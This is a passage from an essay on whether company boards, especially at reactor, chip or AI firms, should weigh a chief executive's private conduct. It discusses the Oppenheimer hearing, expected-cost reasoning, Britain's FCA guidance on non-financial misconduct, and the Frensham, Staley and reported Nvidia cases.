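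Secrecy can also weaken an executive's legal privacy protection. In 2024 France's highest civil court upheld the dismissal of a human resources manager who had hidden a relationship with a union representative at the company. Given the manager's duties, the court treated the concealment as a breach of loyalty. European chief executives therefore have real protection against inquiry into matters unrelated to the job, but much less if they conceal a conflict of interest. In many countries, shareholders or a supervisory board can also remove a director more easily than an employer can dismiss an ordinary employee. Privacy law in those countries may improve a departing chief executive's settlement without saving the job.

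### The Oppenheimer hearing

Defenders of this position also fear that people with other motives could misuse private facts. Their best-known example is J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the committee recommended that the United States not take the initiative in developing a hydrogen bomb. The government developed one anyway, and Oppenheimer had made powerful enemies.

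In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, made grave charges about Oppenheimer's character, loyalty and associations in a letter to the director of the FBI (Campbell, 1954, *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*). The Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December, and a three-man board held hearings the following spring. Time's *A Matter of Character* reported that the board's majority cleared him of disloyalty and praised his discretion with secrets. The majority still advised against restoring his clearance, because it found him "less than candid" and thought any doubt should count against him.

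The Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one on 29 June 1954 to deny Oppenheimer a security clearance. The law required it to consider "the character, associations, and loyalty" of the people it employed. The Commission listed six episodes as evidence of defects of character, most of them false or contradictory statements to officials (Atomic Energy Commission, 1954). The most serious dated from 1943, after a friend, Haakon Chevalier, had sounded Oppenheimer out about passing information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer had refused, but he waited months to report the approach, then gave an intelligence officer an invented account and withheld Chevalier's name. Under associations, the Commission cited his Communist friends and his donations before and during the war, and his continued meetings with Chevalier.

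Henry Smyth, the commissioner who dissented, read the same file differently. The Communists Oppenheimer had been close to were his brother, his sister-in-law, a former fiancée, and his wife, who had left the party before they married. His contacts since the war included a chance meeting in the street with two former students. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, thought the lie about Chevalier inexcusable. But investigators had watched Oppenheimer for much of 11 years, checking his letters and telephone calls, and had found no sign that he ever gave away a secret.

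The Commission said that it attached no importance to Oppenheimer's opinion on the hydrogen bomb, but there are good reasons to suspect that policy played a part. The original charges had included his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme, and Smyth considered those charges the most important. One of the six episodes the Commission cited was his failure to pass on a colleague's letter during the debate over the bomb. Officials had also known about most of his associations for years and had kept employing him. His consultant's contract was due to expire the next day, so the Commission could have ended his access without any finding about him. Its ruling on his character damaged his standing with others who might have taken his advice.

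Private life can become a means of removing someone for their views. The Commission said that Oppenheimer was "entitled to his opinion", so it could not openly punish him for it, but it could lawfully weigh his friendships and his old lies. An opponent then needs only a long enough file, and Smyth thought few people could survive 15 years of such scrutiny without having their actions misread. A chief executive who delays a profitable product on safety grounds could be vulnerable in the same way. Directors who want the product released can hardly dismiss someone for being too careful, but they might suddenly object to an affair they have known about for years.

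In December 2022 Jennifer Granholm, the energy secretary, vacated the 1954 decision on J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, she noted in her order that the ruling appeared to have much more to do with discrediting him than with security. The New York Sun's *What's the Point of Restoring Oppenheimer's Security Clearance?* questioned whether she had the authority and asked whether she was playing the same politics in reverse.

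The Oppenheimer case is weaker support for a complete ban on considering private life than it first appears. Oppenheimer misled an intelligence officer about attempted spying while he headed a weapons laboratory. That conduct was connected with his job, so a ban would not have excluded it, though it would have excluded most of his friendships. Smyth in effect applied a nexus test instead of a complete ban, writing that character and associations mattered "only insofar as they bear on" the risk of revealing secrets.

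### Violence, addiction and blackmail

Nagel's remark about a former wife implies that a board should ignore violence at home. Few people accept this. The political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, whom Mendus quotes, think the public rightly took notice when the head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission was accused of beating his wife. Newspapers that defended Bill Clinton's privacy in January 1992 also made exceptions, according to The New York Review of Books. The Los Angeles Times suggested one for offences such as rape and harassment, and The New York Times made one for private conduct that arguably affected performance or fitness for office.

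Of these two exceptions, only the one for grave offences does not depend on the job, so a defender can adopt it without accepting a nexus test. The board would leave the matter to the police and act on a conviction, once a court with proper powers had established the facts. But many victims of domestic violence never go to the police, and a board with strong evidence and no prosecution would have to keep working with the person as if it knew nothing.

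Addiction is a hard case for those who would leave private life out of the judgment, because at a company that runs reactors, the first visible harm might be an accident. They would normally have the board judge the chief executive's work, expecting it to notice if drinking harms performance and leaving the drinking to a doctor if it doesn't. Here they have to either accept the risk of an accident or let the board ask whether the person is fit to make decisions in an emergency. That question involves no moral judgment, but it does connect private life with the job.

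A secret known to a foreign state is an even harder case for those who would leave private life out of the judgment. They have a good reply, that blackmail depends on the threat of punishment. If boards never dismissed anyone for lawful private conduct, a foreign agency would have less to threaten executives with, and executives would have less reason to hide things from their own lawyers. But a board can promise only its own tolerance. A spouse, a parent or a journalist may be less forgiving, and an agency can also exploit affection or debt without threatening anyone. Even Smyth would have given up Oppenheimer's talents if he had doubted Oppenheimer's "ability to hold his tongue".

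The exceptions for addiction and blackmail turn the position into a nexus test, because they are justified only by a danger to the work, and any other private fact that posed the same danger would also have to count. The position still differs from an ordinary nexus test in its reluctance to search. Applying a nexus test means gathering facts about a person's life and checking them for a link to the job. A defender of privacy would have directors wait until something in the business gives them cause to look, such as an unexplained contract, a missed meeting or a warning from officials. *Beam v. Stewart* supports that restraint, but waiting is most dangerous at a company where the first warning may be the theft of a weapon design.

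## The case for treating private conduct as evidence of character

A board that waits for a warning sign in the business may not get one until after an accident. People who treat private conduct as evidence of character therefore want directors to consider it earlier. They think a company with dangerous technology should use any indication of character it can get.

### The argument step by step

1. At a safety-critical organisation, leaders often make high-stakes decisions that nobody else can check in time.
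2. The outcome of those decisions depends on the leader's honesty and self-restraint.
3. Powerful people are least supervised in their private lives.
4. Private life is therefore informative about how they act when nobody is checking.

Suppose an engineer at a company that runs nuclear reactors calls the chief executive late at night about a possible crack in a cooling pipe. The evidence is ambiguous, and a shutdown would cost millions and embarrass the chief executive in front of investors. For a few hours, only the two of them know. Whether the board and the regulator hear about the crack depends largely on the chief executive's willingness to report bad news.

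Dennis Thompson, a political philosopher at Harvard, makes a similar point about presidents in *Constitutional Character* (2010). He argues that citizens may not learn in time what a president has authorised in secret, so they "have to rely on dispositions". Freese (2026), in *Safety Cannot Depend on CEO Character*, prefers rules and independent oversight that work whoever is in charge.

Private conduct is plausibly evidence of character because it is less supervised than conduct at work. At work a chief executive deals with auditors, lawyers and minuted meetings, so good behaviour there may only show that the checks are working. There are fewer checks at home, so a person who keeps promises only when someone can enforce them is more likely to break them there.

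The inference from conduct at home to conduct at work is weaker. A chief executive might lie to a spouse for fear of losing the children and have no comparable reason to lie about the condition of a pipe. Thompson himself thinks character is "fragmented" and cites situationist research in support. Defenders of the argument can accept much of this, because they only need private deceit to make deceit at work somewhat more likely. Several studies of executives have tried to test whether it does.

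### Why power might reduce privacy

Thompson's earlier work on political ethics helps explain why a chief executive might have to accept more scrutiny than a cashier. He argued in a 1987 book that officials' private lives deserve some protection, but that officials "should not expect to enjoy the same protection as ordinary citizens do" because a democracy has to hold them to account (quoted in Devine, *The Political Privacy Dilemma*).

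*Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity* (Dobel, 1988) reviews a book by Thompson and sets out his standards for scrutinising officials' private lives. Scrutiny may increase with the importance of the office. It is legitimate where private behaviour has a causal or symbolic connection with the office, as when Attorney General Griffin Bell belonged to a club that discriminated. Officials who make their personal life part of their public image also open it to inspection. Superiors, rather than the public, should generally scrutinise career officials.

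Thompson's democratic argument doesn't apply directly to chief executives, because the public doesn't elect them. The underlying concern still applies, because people who live near a reactor depend on decisions they can't see or control. A chief executive is most like a career official, who is hired and can be dismissed. By analogy, a chief executive might be obliged to answer the board's questions about private matters, but not a newspaper's.

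In *Private Life and Public Office* (2004), Thompson called the preoccupation with private vice a public vice in itself. His work supports the claim that power reduces privacy. But he did not infer bad public conduct from bad private conduct, so his work gives little support to the claim that private life predicts performance.

Devine, a philosopher at Swansea University, argues that scrutiny can also damage the judgment it is meant to assess. People who expect exposure have reason to live cautiously and avoid experiences that would teach them something. Leaders also need friends who keep them grounded, and somewhere to admit mistakes without having to defend themselves. Being able to admit mistakes this way matters a great deal at a company that has to learn from near misses. Devine bases this argument on incentives and does not try to measure how politicians respond to them. An inquiry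 by a board would probably do less of this harm than press coverage, as long as it stayed confidential.

### Dickerson's list

In the 1990s, President Clinton's critics made several arguments for treating his private life as a public matter. The journalist John Dickerson collected five of them when Jensen Huang went to Washington to testify in December 2026, and asked in *The Character Test for a Man Nobody Elected* (2026) whether they also apply to Huang as the head of Nvidia.

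- **Private recklessness predicts public recklessness.** Reporters have described relationships between Huang and two employees, against company policy. Federal investigators are also examining Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, where Alice Huang worked.
- **Someone who lies about small things will lie about large ones.** Wired reported that Nvidia's directors asked Huang about Alice Huang in October 2025 and that he denied any inappropriate relationship.
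- **A secret exposes its owner to blackmail.** Officials have told congressional staff that they have no evidence Beijing directed the affair. Clinton's critics thought it was enough that someone could use such a secret.
- **One episode implies a pattern, so investigators should keep digging.** The press has reported three affairs.
- **Power buys no shelter.** The Supreme Court let a civil suit against Clinton go ahead while he was president. Nvidia's board did remove Huang, but it took him back after President Trump had intervened.

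Dickerson thinks Huang's case "fits the theory better than Clinton's did". He leaves open whether Huang's importance to the economy calls for more scrutiny of his character or more tolerance of his failings. He also points out that people apply these standards selectively. Trump leads the party that impeached Clinton, but he defends Huang as Clinton's defenders did, saying Huang showed "bad judgment" in his personal life and did nothing else wrong.

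Only the arguments about recklessness, lying and patterns concern character. The blackmail argument does not, since an entirely honest person with a hidden illness could be open to blackmail, and the argument about shelter is a demand for equal treatment. If Wired's report is right, the most serious item is the denial to the directors. But it is little evidence on whether private life predicts conduct at work, because the directors were asking about a customer's executive, so a false answer was already misconduct at work. Misleading a board is a separate ground for dismissal, and Tian (2026) describes the removal that way in *Nvidia's board ousted Jensen Huang for a "lack of candor"*.

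Dickerson asks what weight Congress should give Huang's assurances about AI if he misled the people overseeing him. On 1 December, Huang told House members that he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy, that he had not shared sensitive company information with her, and that he knew of no diversion of Nvidia's chips to China. A past lie to the board would be a reason to check those statements but would not show they were false.

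Siegler (2026), writing in the technology press after the board had removed Huang, argued in *NFIDELITY* that once there is more than one infidelity, the issue becomes "judgement, leadership, hubris, and ultimately power". Repetition makes the conduct harder to explain as a single lapse, but it also matters what the person repeats. Two relationships with employees would twice breach a rule that protects staff, while two affairs with strangers would only repeat the infidelity. The number of known episodes also depends on how hard people look for them.

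A 1994 Los Angeles Times column argued that Clinton's conduct also mattered because a president works largely by persuasion, so doubts about his sincerity make him worse at the job. Similar doubts about a chief executive, fair or not, make it harder to persuade a regulator to trust a safety assessment.

### Dey's advice to boards

Aiyesha Dey of Harvard Business School thinks boards should examine character above all when they hire, because her research links rule-breaking and materialism in executives' private lives to misconduct at their companies. In *When Hiring CEOs, Focus on Character* (2022), she writes that boards may order background checks on outside candidates but rarely on people they promote from within. One person told her, "We don't care what they're doing off the job, and we probably should."

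She thinks directors should treat a speeding ticket or an expensive house as a warning sign, especially if an offence was recent or repeated, but should not reject someone for that alone.

Dey's opening example is Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan. Japanese authorities charged him with financial misconduct in 2018. He called the allegations meritless and fled the country before trial. Dey sees earlier clues in his parties at Versailles, his yacht and his complaints about pay. Such clues are easier to see in hindsight, since plenty of executives own yachts and never face charges. By Dey's measure, 58% of the chief executives she studied were materialistic, so a board that avoided all of them would lose more than half of its candidates.

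Her advice is easier to defend for hiring than for dismissal. If two candidates are about equally good, a board loses little by choosing the one with the cleaner record. It loses much more by removing a chief executive, so dismissal needs a stronger justification.

### The argument from stakes

Some people who find the evidence from private life weak still think it should count where a mistake could be catastrophic. Their reasoning is a comparison of expected costs. A board should remove the chief executive if

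added chance of disaster × cost of disaster > cost of removal.

The added chance is the difference between keeping this person and appointing the likely successor. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Biscuit manufacturer | Reactor operator |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the worst disaster | $1 billion | $500 billion |
| Cost of removal | $100 million | $1 billion |
| Added chance needed to justify removal | 10% | 0.2% |

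The reactor operator should act on a risk fifty times smaller. To see whether private conduct could indicate even that much risk, imagine 1,000 chief executives, of whom 50 would hide a serious hazard. Suppose that 40% of those 50 (20 people) have a record of serious deceit in private, compared with 20% of the other 950 (190 people). If a board discovers such a record, the chance that its chief executive would hide a serious hazard rises from 5% to about 9.5% (20 out of 210).

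The record therefore adds 4.5 percentage points to the chance that the executive would hide a serious hazard. If there is a one in ten chance that such a hazard arises, and hiding it leads to disaster half the time, the record raises the chance of disaster by about 0.23 percentage points. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, the added expected loss is roughly $1.1 billion, which is just enough to justify removal. But 190 of the 210 people with such a record would never have hidden anything.

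The result is sensitive to its assumptions, partly because the successor also carries risk. In the calculation, the successor had an average 5% chance of hiding a hazard, but a new chief executive may also know the plant less well. If the change of leadership itself raises the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the benefit of removal falls to about $600 million and the board should keep the current chief executive.

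Wrongly removing a chief executive can do as much harm as wrongly keeping one. If the chief executive was the one holding back an unsafe product, dismissal makes disaster more likely, and the enormous harm of a disaster then counts against the board's decision. Removal can also do great harm, as Huang's defenders argued in Nvidia's case.

Shareholders bear most of the loss when a board removes a chief executive, but the public would bear much of the harm from a disaster, so directors who think only of shareholders will tolerate too much risk.

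A very large assumed loss causes a different problem. Many people who work on AI think the worst outcome is human extinction. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half of whom gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. If a board values that loss at $1,000 trillion, an added chance of one in a million raises the expected loss by $1 billion. A quick temper or a parking fine might plausibly raise the chance by that much, so any flaw could disqualify anyone, including every possible successor.

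In *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), Michael Watkins, a professor at the business school IMD, compared advanced AI to a weapon of mass destruction. He questioned the fitness of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, partly because Altman had reportedly stockpiled guns, gold and gas masks. Stockpiling is lawful, and it could just as easily show that someone takes unlikely disasters seriously. Watkins also offered an illustrative psychological test, modelled on the screening of people who handle weapons of mass destruction. It includes an item on panic attacks in the past year, which many careful and honest people have had.

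High stakes are a good reason for a board to tolerate less added risk, but they do not make weak evidence stronger. A parking fine doesn't show whether a successor would be safer or more dangerous, however high the stakes. The argument from stakes works only for conduct that gives directors reason to expect more danger from the current chief executive than from a successor.

### Good leaders who behaved badly

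The most common objection to this position is that many effective leaders behaved badly in private. Thompson gives the example of Franklin Roosevelt, who led the United States through most of the Second World War although he had extramarital affairs. In the 1884 presidential election, Grover Cleveland had a reputation for public integrity but had acknowledged an illegitimate child. His opponent, James Blaine, was an admirable family man who had profited corruptly from office.

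These cases show that private vice does not always lead to public vice, but most defenders need only claim that it makes public vice more likely. Smoking is dangerous even though some heavy smokers live to ninety. Testing the weaker claim would require comparing how often leaders with and without records of private vice misbehave in their public roles, and a list of famous successes leaves out people whose careers ended early. A chief executive can also be effective without being safe, producing excellent results for years while taking risks that happen to cause no harm.

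Thompson's other example, which is harder to answer, is that most of the leading Watergate conspirators had impeccable private lives. A board that took a quiet home life as proof of honesty would have trusted them. Even if bad private conduct is a useful warning, directors should not relax their other checks because an executive's private conduct is good.

The objection also has less force once defenders say which private conduct they mean. Deceit, recklessness and contempt for rules plausibly bear on safety, because a safe organisation needs people to report bad news, respect safety margins and follow procedures even when they are inconvenient. Forging documents to hide money from a spouse is evidence of deceit. Drink-driving again after being punished for it shows a willingness to endanger strangers and ignore rules. A board could reasonably ask more questions in either case, though neither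 proves that the person would hide a safety defect.

A messy divorce, an unusual relationship between consenting adults or a vulgar house may offend directors while giving them little evidence about safety. An affair is harder to classify. It usually involves deceiving someone, but a spouse may have known and accepted it. One lie told to avoid hurting someone also differs from years of false expense claims and invented business trips. Directors who want to use an affair as evidence of character therefore need to know how the person concealed it, which means asking about details that most people would want to keep private.

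## The case for counting only conduct linked to the job

A board that adopts a nexus test can ignore most of a chief executive's private life. Anyone who raises private conduct must explain how it affects a particular duty of the job and offer some evidence that the danger is real in this case. The test excludes an affair that merely suggests a deceitful character, but it covers an affair with a supplier's sales director, because the chief executive has a say in what the company buys.

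### The links most people accept

The risk that a chief executive could be blackmailed matters most at a company that holds secrets, because a blackmailer could demand a design or the approval of a sale. The risk comes more from hiding the conduct than from the conduct being wrong, so an affair that everyone knows about usually doesn't create it. If the affair is hidden, telling the board's chair removes part of the threat.

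Impairment covers drink, drugs or illness that affects decisions, and how much it matters depends on the job. A chief executive's heavy weekend drinking may do little harm at a publisher but could be disastrous at a company where the chief executive may have to approve an emergency shutdown on a Sunday night. Nuclear operators and the officials who grant security clearances have detailed rules on impairment and coercion.

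A conflict of interest arises when money or affection gives the chief executive a reason to favour someone the company deals with. It is often the easiest problem to fix, because an executive who discloses the interest can stand aside from the decision.

Abuse of authority over staff links private conduct to the job because a junior employee may not feel free to refuse the boss, and colleagues may suspect favouritism even when the employee is willing. But a relationship across ranks is not always an abuse. In *Beckwith v SRA* (2020), a disciplinary tribunal had found a law firm partner guilty of professional misconduct over a sexual encounter with a junior colleague. It called his behaviour inappropriate but found that he had not abused his seniority. The English High Court overturned the misconduct finding, holding that without such abuse he had not broken the profession's rules.

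Even a serious crime may have no clear link to the job. A fraud conviction bears directly on whether someone can be trusted with a company's accounts, but a conviction for violence at home has no such obvious connection. People who would count it usually argue that the person may also endanger staff, or that the public would lose trust in the company.

Dishonesty towards overseers also counts, because a board or regulator that receives false answers cannot do its own job, whatever the answers were about.

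### How Britain's financial regulator applies the test

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Tackling non-financial misconduct in financial services* (PS25/23, 2025) sets out a test for whether conduct is linked to the job. The guidance has been in force since 1 September 2026. It covers only financial firms in Britain, but a board in another industry could borrow the method.

A firm first asks whether the conduct belongs to work or to private life. The FCA can enforce its conduct rules against individuals, but the rules apply only to work because Parliament gave it no power to make such rules for private life. Someone who mistreats a relative while working from home does not break them, nor does someone who abuses a stranger on the way to the office. Mistreating a colleague at the firm's party generally falls within the rules. Misconduct at a manager's private party may too, since the manager's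 staff may have felt obliged to go.

Conduct outside those rules can still count under the fit and proper test if it shows a "material risk" that the person will breach regulatory standards at work. A remote or speculative risk is not enough, and firms should not assume that people will repeat at work what they do at home. Violence or sexual misconduct in private may show a risk to customers or colleagues, and dishonesty is "always relevant".

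Private misconduct may also count without any risk of repetition if it shows a willingness to disregard ethical or legal obligations, abuse a position of trust or exploit vulnerable people. The same applies if it is so serious that keeping the person in post could undermine public confidence in the regulatory system. An offence that led to a prison sentence, even a suspended one, is likely to be serious enough, depending on how old it is and whether the person has reformed.

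Firms generally need not monitor their employees' private lives or personal social media accounts. They need to look into them only if they have a good reason, such as an allegation that, if true, would cast doubt on the person's fitness. The FCA does not expect firms to investigate allegations that are trivial, implausible or irrelevant to fitness. The police or another authority will often be better placed to investigate, so the FCA accepts that firms will often rely on convictions and official findings. A firm should still do what it reasonably can, which may mean asking the person for an explanation.

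An unproven allegation can trigger a report to the regulator. A firm must tell the FCA within seven business days if it learns of information that would reasonably be material to a senior manager's fitness. This includes an ongoing criminal investigation. The FCA says it treats unproven allegations with caution and updates its records when it learns the outcome.

Senior managers must also disclose information that the regulator would reasonably expect to receive. The FCA has now made explicit that this includes facts about their private lives that are material to fitness. In a separate consultation it gave insolvency proceedings and a prosecution for fraud as examples. Two legal practitioners and a trade body called the duty intrusive and doubted that it fitted the legal limits on the conduct rules. The FCA replied that it was clarifying an existing duty. This is slightly odd, because a senior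 manager can break the conduct rules by hiding something that did not itself break them.

### What changed from the draft

The FCA's *CP25/18* (2025), the draft published in July, extended further into private life. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) objected that parts of it set a disproportionately high standard of behaviour in matters wholly unconnected to work. The FCA received 79 responses and made several changes.

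| Subject | July 2025 draft | Final text | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "A risk" of breaching standards | A "material risk" | Sixteen respondents asked when firms had to investigate private life |
| Minor driving offences | Could count if frequently repeated | FCA dropped the example but kept the principle about repeated breaches | Firms would have needed widespread background checks |
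| Unproven allegations | Failure to establish the truth was no reason not to report | FCA deleted the sentence but kept the duty to notify | Respondents feared unfairness and lawsuits; the FCA feared needless compliance work |
| Lawful views on social media | "Controversial or offensive" views did not in themselves call fitness into question | FCA deleted "offensive" | Firms worried about the effect on staff and culture |
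| Public confidence | Firms to weigh it as the FCA does | Firms need not use it as a separate criterion | Three respondents objected, for example because a small firm might find it difficult to judge |

Most of these changes narrow the test, although deleting "offensive" leaves firms slightly more room to act. Mondaq's *10 things you need to know about the FCA's finalised guidance* calls the "material risk" threshold the most important change. In *Non-financial misconduct*, the lawyer David Hamilton reports that some critics think the final version still stretches the regulator's remit.

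The critics have a point about the phrase "willingness to disregard ethical or legal obligations". Seven respondents warned that it would make firms judge people's personal ethics. The FCA kept the phrase, replying that firms would rely on objective evidence of repeated misconduct. But the phrase itself doesn't require repetition, so a firm could treat a single broken promise as evidence of such a willingness and end up judging character, which a nexus test is supposed to avoid.

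### Frensham and the conviction outside work

Jon Frensham was an independent financial adviser and the only person the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) had approved to run his firm. In March 2017 a jury convicted him of attempting to meet a child under 16 after sexual grooming, and the judge gave him a 22-month suspended sentence. The offence involved neither his clients nor money. In 2020 the FCA decided to ban him from the industry, and he challenged the decision before the Upper Tribunal. *Jon Frensham v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2021) was the tribunal's first ruling on a ban based on a crime that involved no dishonesty and was unrelated to the person's regulated work.

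The tribunal largely followed *Beckwith*. A regulator may act on private conduct only when it "realistically touches on" the person's practice of the profession, and the regulator must connect the conduct to standards in its own code.

The FCA argued that a man who had tried to exploit a child might also exploit clients who trusted him. The tribunal found this "speculative and unconvincing". The FCA had offered no criminological or psychological evidence for it. Frensham's dealings with clients had given no cause for concern in the four years since his conviction, and the FCA had let him keep trading throughout.

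The FCA also argued that the public would lose confidence in the industry if he stayed. The tribunal thought this a better argument but found the evidence mixed, since about 30 of his 93 clients had left after the publicity but the rest had stayed. If the conviction had been the only ground, the tribunal would probably have asked the FCA to reconsider.

Frensham still lost. He had committed the offence while on bail over an earlier matter that never led to a charge, and the tribunal took his breach of the bail conditions as evidence that he might also disregard regulatory obligations. He had also failed to tell the FCA about two arrests and his time in custody, which for a while left nobody available to run the firm. He also did not report that his professional body had refused to renew a certificate he needed and later decided to expel him. He had decided that the regulator did not need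 to know these things, but the tribunal held that this was for the regulator to judge. It remarked that people often ruin their case by how they deal with the consequences of an offence.

The barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court's *An end to non-professional professional misconduct?* (2021) treated the ruling as a further warning to regulators to explain exactly how private conduct breaches a professional code. The law firm Cohen & Gresser's *Non-financial misconduct reassessed in light of Frensham v The Financial Conduct Authority* drew a lesson for the people they regulate, emphasising that Frensham's lack of openness was what sustained the ban.

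A similar case might turn out differently now. In 2021 the tribunal noted that the FCA's guidance identified no offences as serious enough to disqualify someone automatically. The new guidance still has no automatic bar, but a suspended prison sentence is now likely to count as serious enough, and the FCA says it need not show measurable damage to public confidence. That makes a ban based on the conviction alone easier to defend, even though the evidence connecting such a crime with financial advice has not improved.

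### Staley and the letter about Epstein

Jes Staley became chief executive of Barclays in December 2015. In October 2019 the bank wrote to the FCA, which had asked about his relationship with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved the letter, which said that the two did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before he joined the bank.

According to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025), Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends in their emails. MPA's *Staley also fined £1.1 million over misleading statements* reports that the FCA also found the two were in contact days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment in October 2015, and indirectly in 2016 and 2017.

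Staley argued that the letter described the relationship accurately. In June 2025 the Upper Tribunal disagreed, finding that he knew both statements were inaccurate and was reckless in approving them, according to *Staley v FCA* (2025), a summary by the barristers' chambers 4 Stone Buildings. The tribunal thought he had a reason to play down the friendship and had not expected the full extent of the emails to come out. It upheld the ban on his holding senior posts but cut his fine from £1.8 million to £1.1 million.

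In *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), the Upper Tribunal had to decide whether Staley had acted without integrity or openness over the inaccurate letter, whether he was fit for a senior post, and how large the penalty should be. Fountain Court Chambers' *Landmark decision on integrity in financial services cases* (2025) lists the three rules he broke, which required him to act with integrity, be open with regulators and disclose what they would expect to know. The FCA did not have to prove that the friendship itself made him unfit to run a bank.

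### Was the overseer entitled to ask?

Staley's case suggests that candour is the ideal link between private conduct and the job, provided the board or regulator was entitled to an answer. It then has to judge only whether a statement made to it was true, not anyone's friendships or marriage.

Suppose the chair of a company that writes flight-control software asks the chief executive, out of curiosity, whether they have ever been unfaithful. The chief executive is having an affair with a neighbour and says no. A nexus test counts only conduct linked to the job, so it would ignore the affair but count the lie, because the chair oversees the chief executive. If every false answer counts, a chair who wanted to remove the chief executive could create a link to the job by asking an embarrassing question, and the test would protect only people who are willing to confess.

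Defenders of the test can reply that it should apply to overseers' questions as well as to the conduct, so overseers may ask only when a truthful answer could bear on the job. Candour is then not an independent link, because a question is relevant only if it involves coercion, conflict of interest or one of the other links. When Nvidia's directors reportedly asked Jensen Huang about Alice Huang, the question was proper because she had worked for a customer. The same question about someone with no tie to the business would have been much harder to justify.

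This reply is hard to apply because overseers often can't tell whether a fact matters until they hear it. An executive who decides what is relevant may, like Frensham, always find a reason to keep quiet. But if the overseer decides, there may be no limit on what it can ask.

The best solution is for the company and its chief executive to agree in advance on what the executive must disclose. When Frensham kept quiet about his arrests, the FCA's published criteria already included criminal investigations, so he could have known that the arrests mattered. A company could be equally clear in the chief executive's contract by requiring disclosure of arrests, large debts, approaches from foreign officials, and relationships with staff, customers and suppliers.

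Executives can also decline to answer. Directors then know they are missing something, rather than acting on a false belief as they might after a lie. But if only people with secrets refuse, refusing amounts to admitting to one. It helps if the chair asks only whether the chief executive is in a relationship with anyone who works for the company, a customer, a supplier or a competitor, because someone having an affair with a neighbour can then truthfully say no.

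A lie in answer to an improper question should therefore count for little. It shows that the person will lie to protect their privacy, which many honest people would do, and is much weaker evidence of whether they would hide a software fault. Under the FCA's stricter text, dishonesty outside work is "always relevant", which, read literally, includes lying to a spouse. A firm following that text can give such a lie very little weight but cannot treat it as irrelevant.

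### Applying the test to the five kinds of conduct

The affair with the neighbour should not count, because it is lawful and unconnected with work. But the chief executive may be desperate to keep it secret, and someone who wants the company's code could exploit that. If any secret were enough of a link to the job, the test would exclude almost nothing at a company with valuable technology. The board should therefore ask for evidence of a realistic threat, such as a person who knows the secret and has some interest in the company's work.

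The relationship with an engineer on the staff counts because the chief executive controls the engineer's career and has broken a rule that exists for that reason. Breaking the rule would be a weaker ground on its own, because a company could forbid executives to do anything embarrassing, which would make every embarrassment a breach. Directors need to be able to name the danger to the work that a rule is meant to prevent.

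The drink-driving conviction is harder to place. The conduct was unlawful but unconnected with work, and its relevance depends on how the directors describe it. If they describe it as one bad decision on holiday, it has no link to flight-control software. If they describe it as a sign of alcohol dependence, it raises a question of impairment. If they describe it as a willingness to endanger others and break safety rules, it seems to bear on the whole job. The FCA tried a similarly broad description in Frensham's case, and the tribunal asked for evidence. A board could likewise check for earlier offences or signs of drinking at work before accepting the broader description.

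The chief executive's gambling debt to a rival's adviser is the clearest example of private conduct linked to the job. The adviser has a competing interest, can use the debt to put pressure on the chief executive, and has already asked about unreleased code. The debt counts under this test even though gambling is lawful.

Denying the debt when the chair asked about it also counts, because the chair had good reason to ask. The denial may matter more than the debt itself, since the board could have dealt with the debt by restricting the chief executive's access to the code.

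### When public disapproval is the only link

A chief executive has to keep the trust of customers, staff, investors and governments. Strong disapproval of the chief executive's private life may damage that trust, and the work may suffer as a result. Directors can therefore link almost anything unpopular to the job. In a country where many customers despise gay people, a gay chief executive could be judged unfit without doing anything wrong or posing any danger.

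Courts have tried to set a limit. The High Court warned in *Beckwith* that "popular outcry is not proof" that a matter falls within a regulator's remit. In *Frensham* the tribunal asked whether members of the public who knew the facts would lose confidence in the profession. That test excludes panic based on rumour, but well-informed people can still be prejudiced, and they can disagree, as Frensham's clients did.

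The courts' rulings are hard to predict from this question. In a 2018 case that the tribunal also discussed, a solicitor had been convicted of sexual assault and racially aggravated assault, both committed at a rowing club dinner. The High Court thought public confidence would suffer if he returned to practice too soon, and increased his suspension from one year to four. In *Beckwith* it found that the partner had damaged his own reputation but not his profession's. The difference between a crime and a consensual encounter explains much of the gap between these outcomes, but neither case shows a board how to measure how much disapproval is enough.

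The FCA's guidance is based on the type of misconduct, so it doesn't require measurement. The FCA also accepts that firms may reasonably leave separate judgments about public confidence to the regulator, which considers itself better placed to make them. A chipmaker or an AI company has no equivalent regulator, so its directors would have to make a judgment that the FCA does not require even of banks.

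If directors remove a chief executive because customers are cancelling contracts, they should give that as the reason and not call the person unfit. They can at least try to estimate the commercial loss.

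## The case for depending less on any one leader

The nexus test and the argument from character both require a board to judge the chief executive. A fourth position is that this is the wrong safeguard. If one person's affair or gambling debt can endanger a company or a technology, too much depends on that person, and the board should reduce that dependence instead of inspecting the person's private life more closely. A board can misjudge a candidate, and someone who was sound when appointed may be ill, in debt or in a compromising relationship ten years later. Freese's preference for rules that work whoever is in charge is one version of this view. Patel (2026), who runs a group that works with union-sponsored pension funds, applies it to Nvidia in *Nvidia shows what happens when a board forgets its job*, writing that a chief executive "is not supposed to be personally critical to a company's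 fortunes".

### How researchers measure dependence on one person

Measuring key-person risk means comparing a company under its present leader with the same company under the likely replacement, but nobody can observe both at once. Ordinary changes of chief executive are a poor guide because boards often dismiss people when the business is already in trouble. Researchers therefore study absences that boards did not choose.

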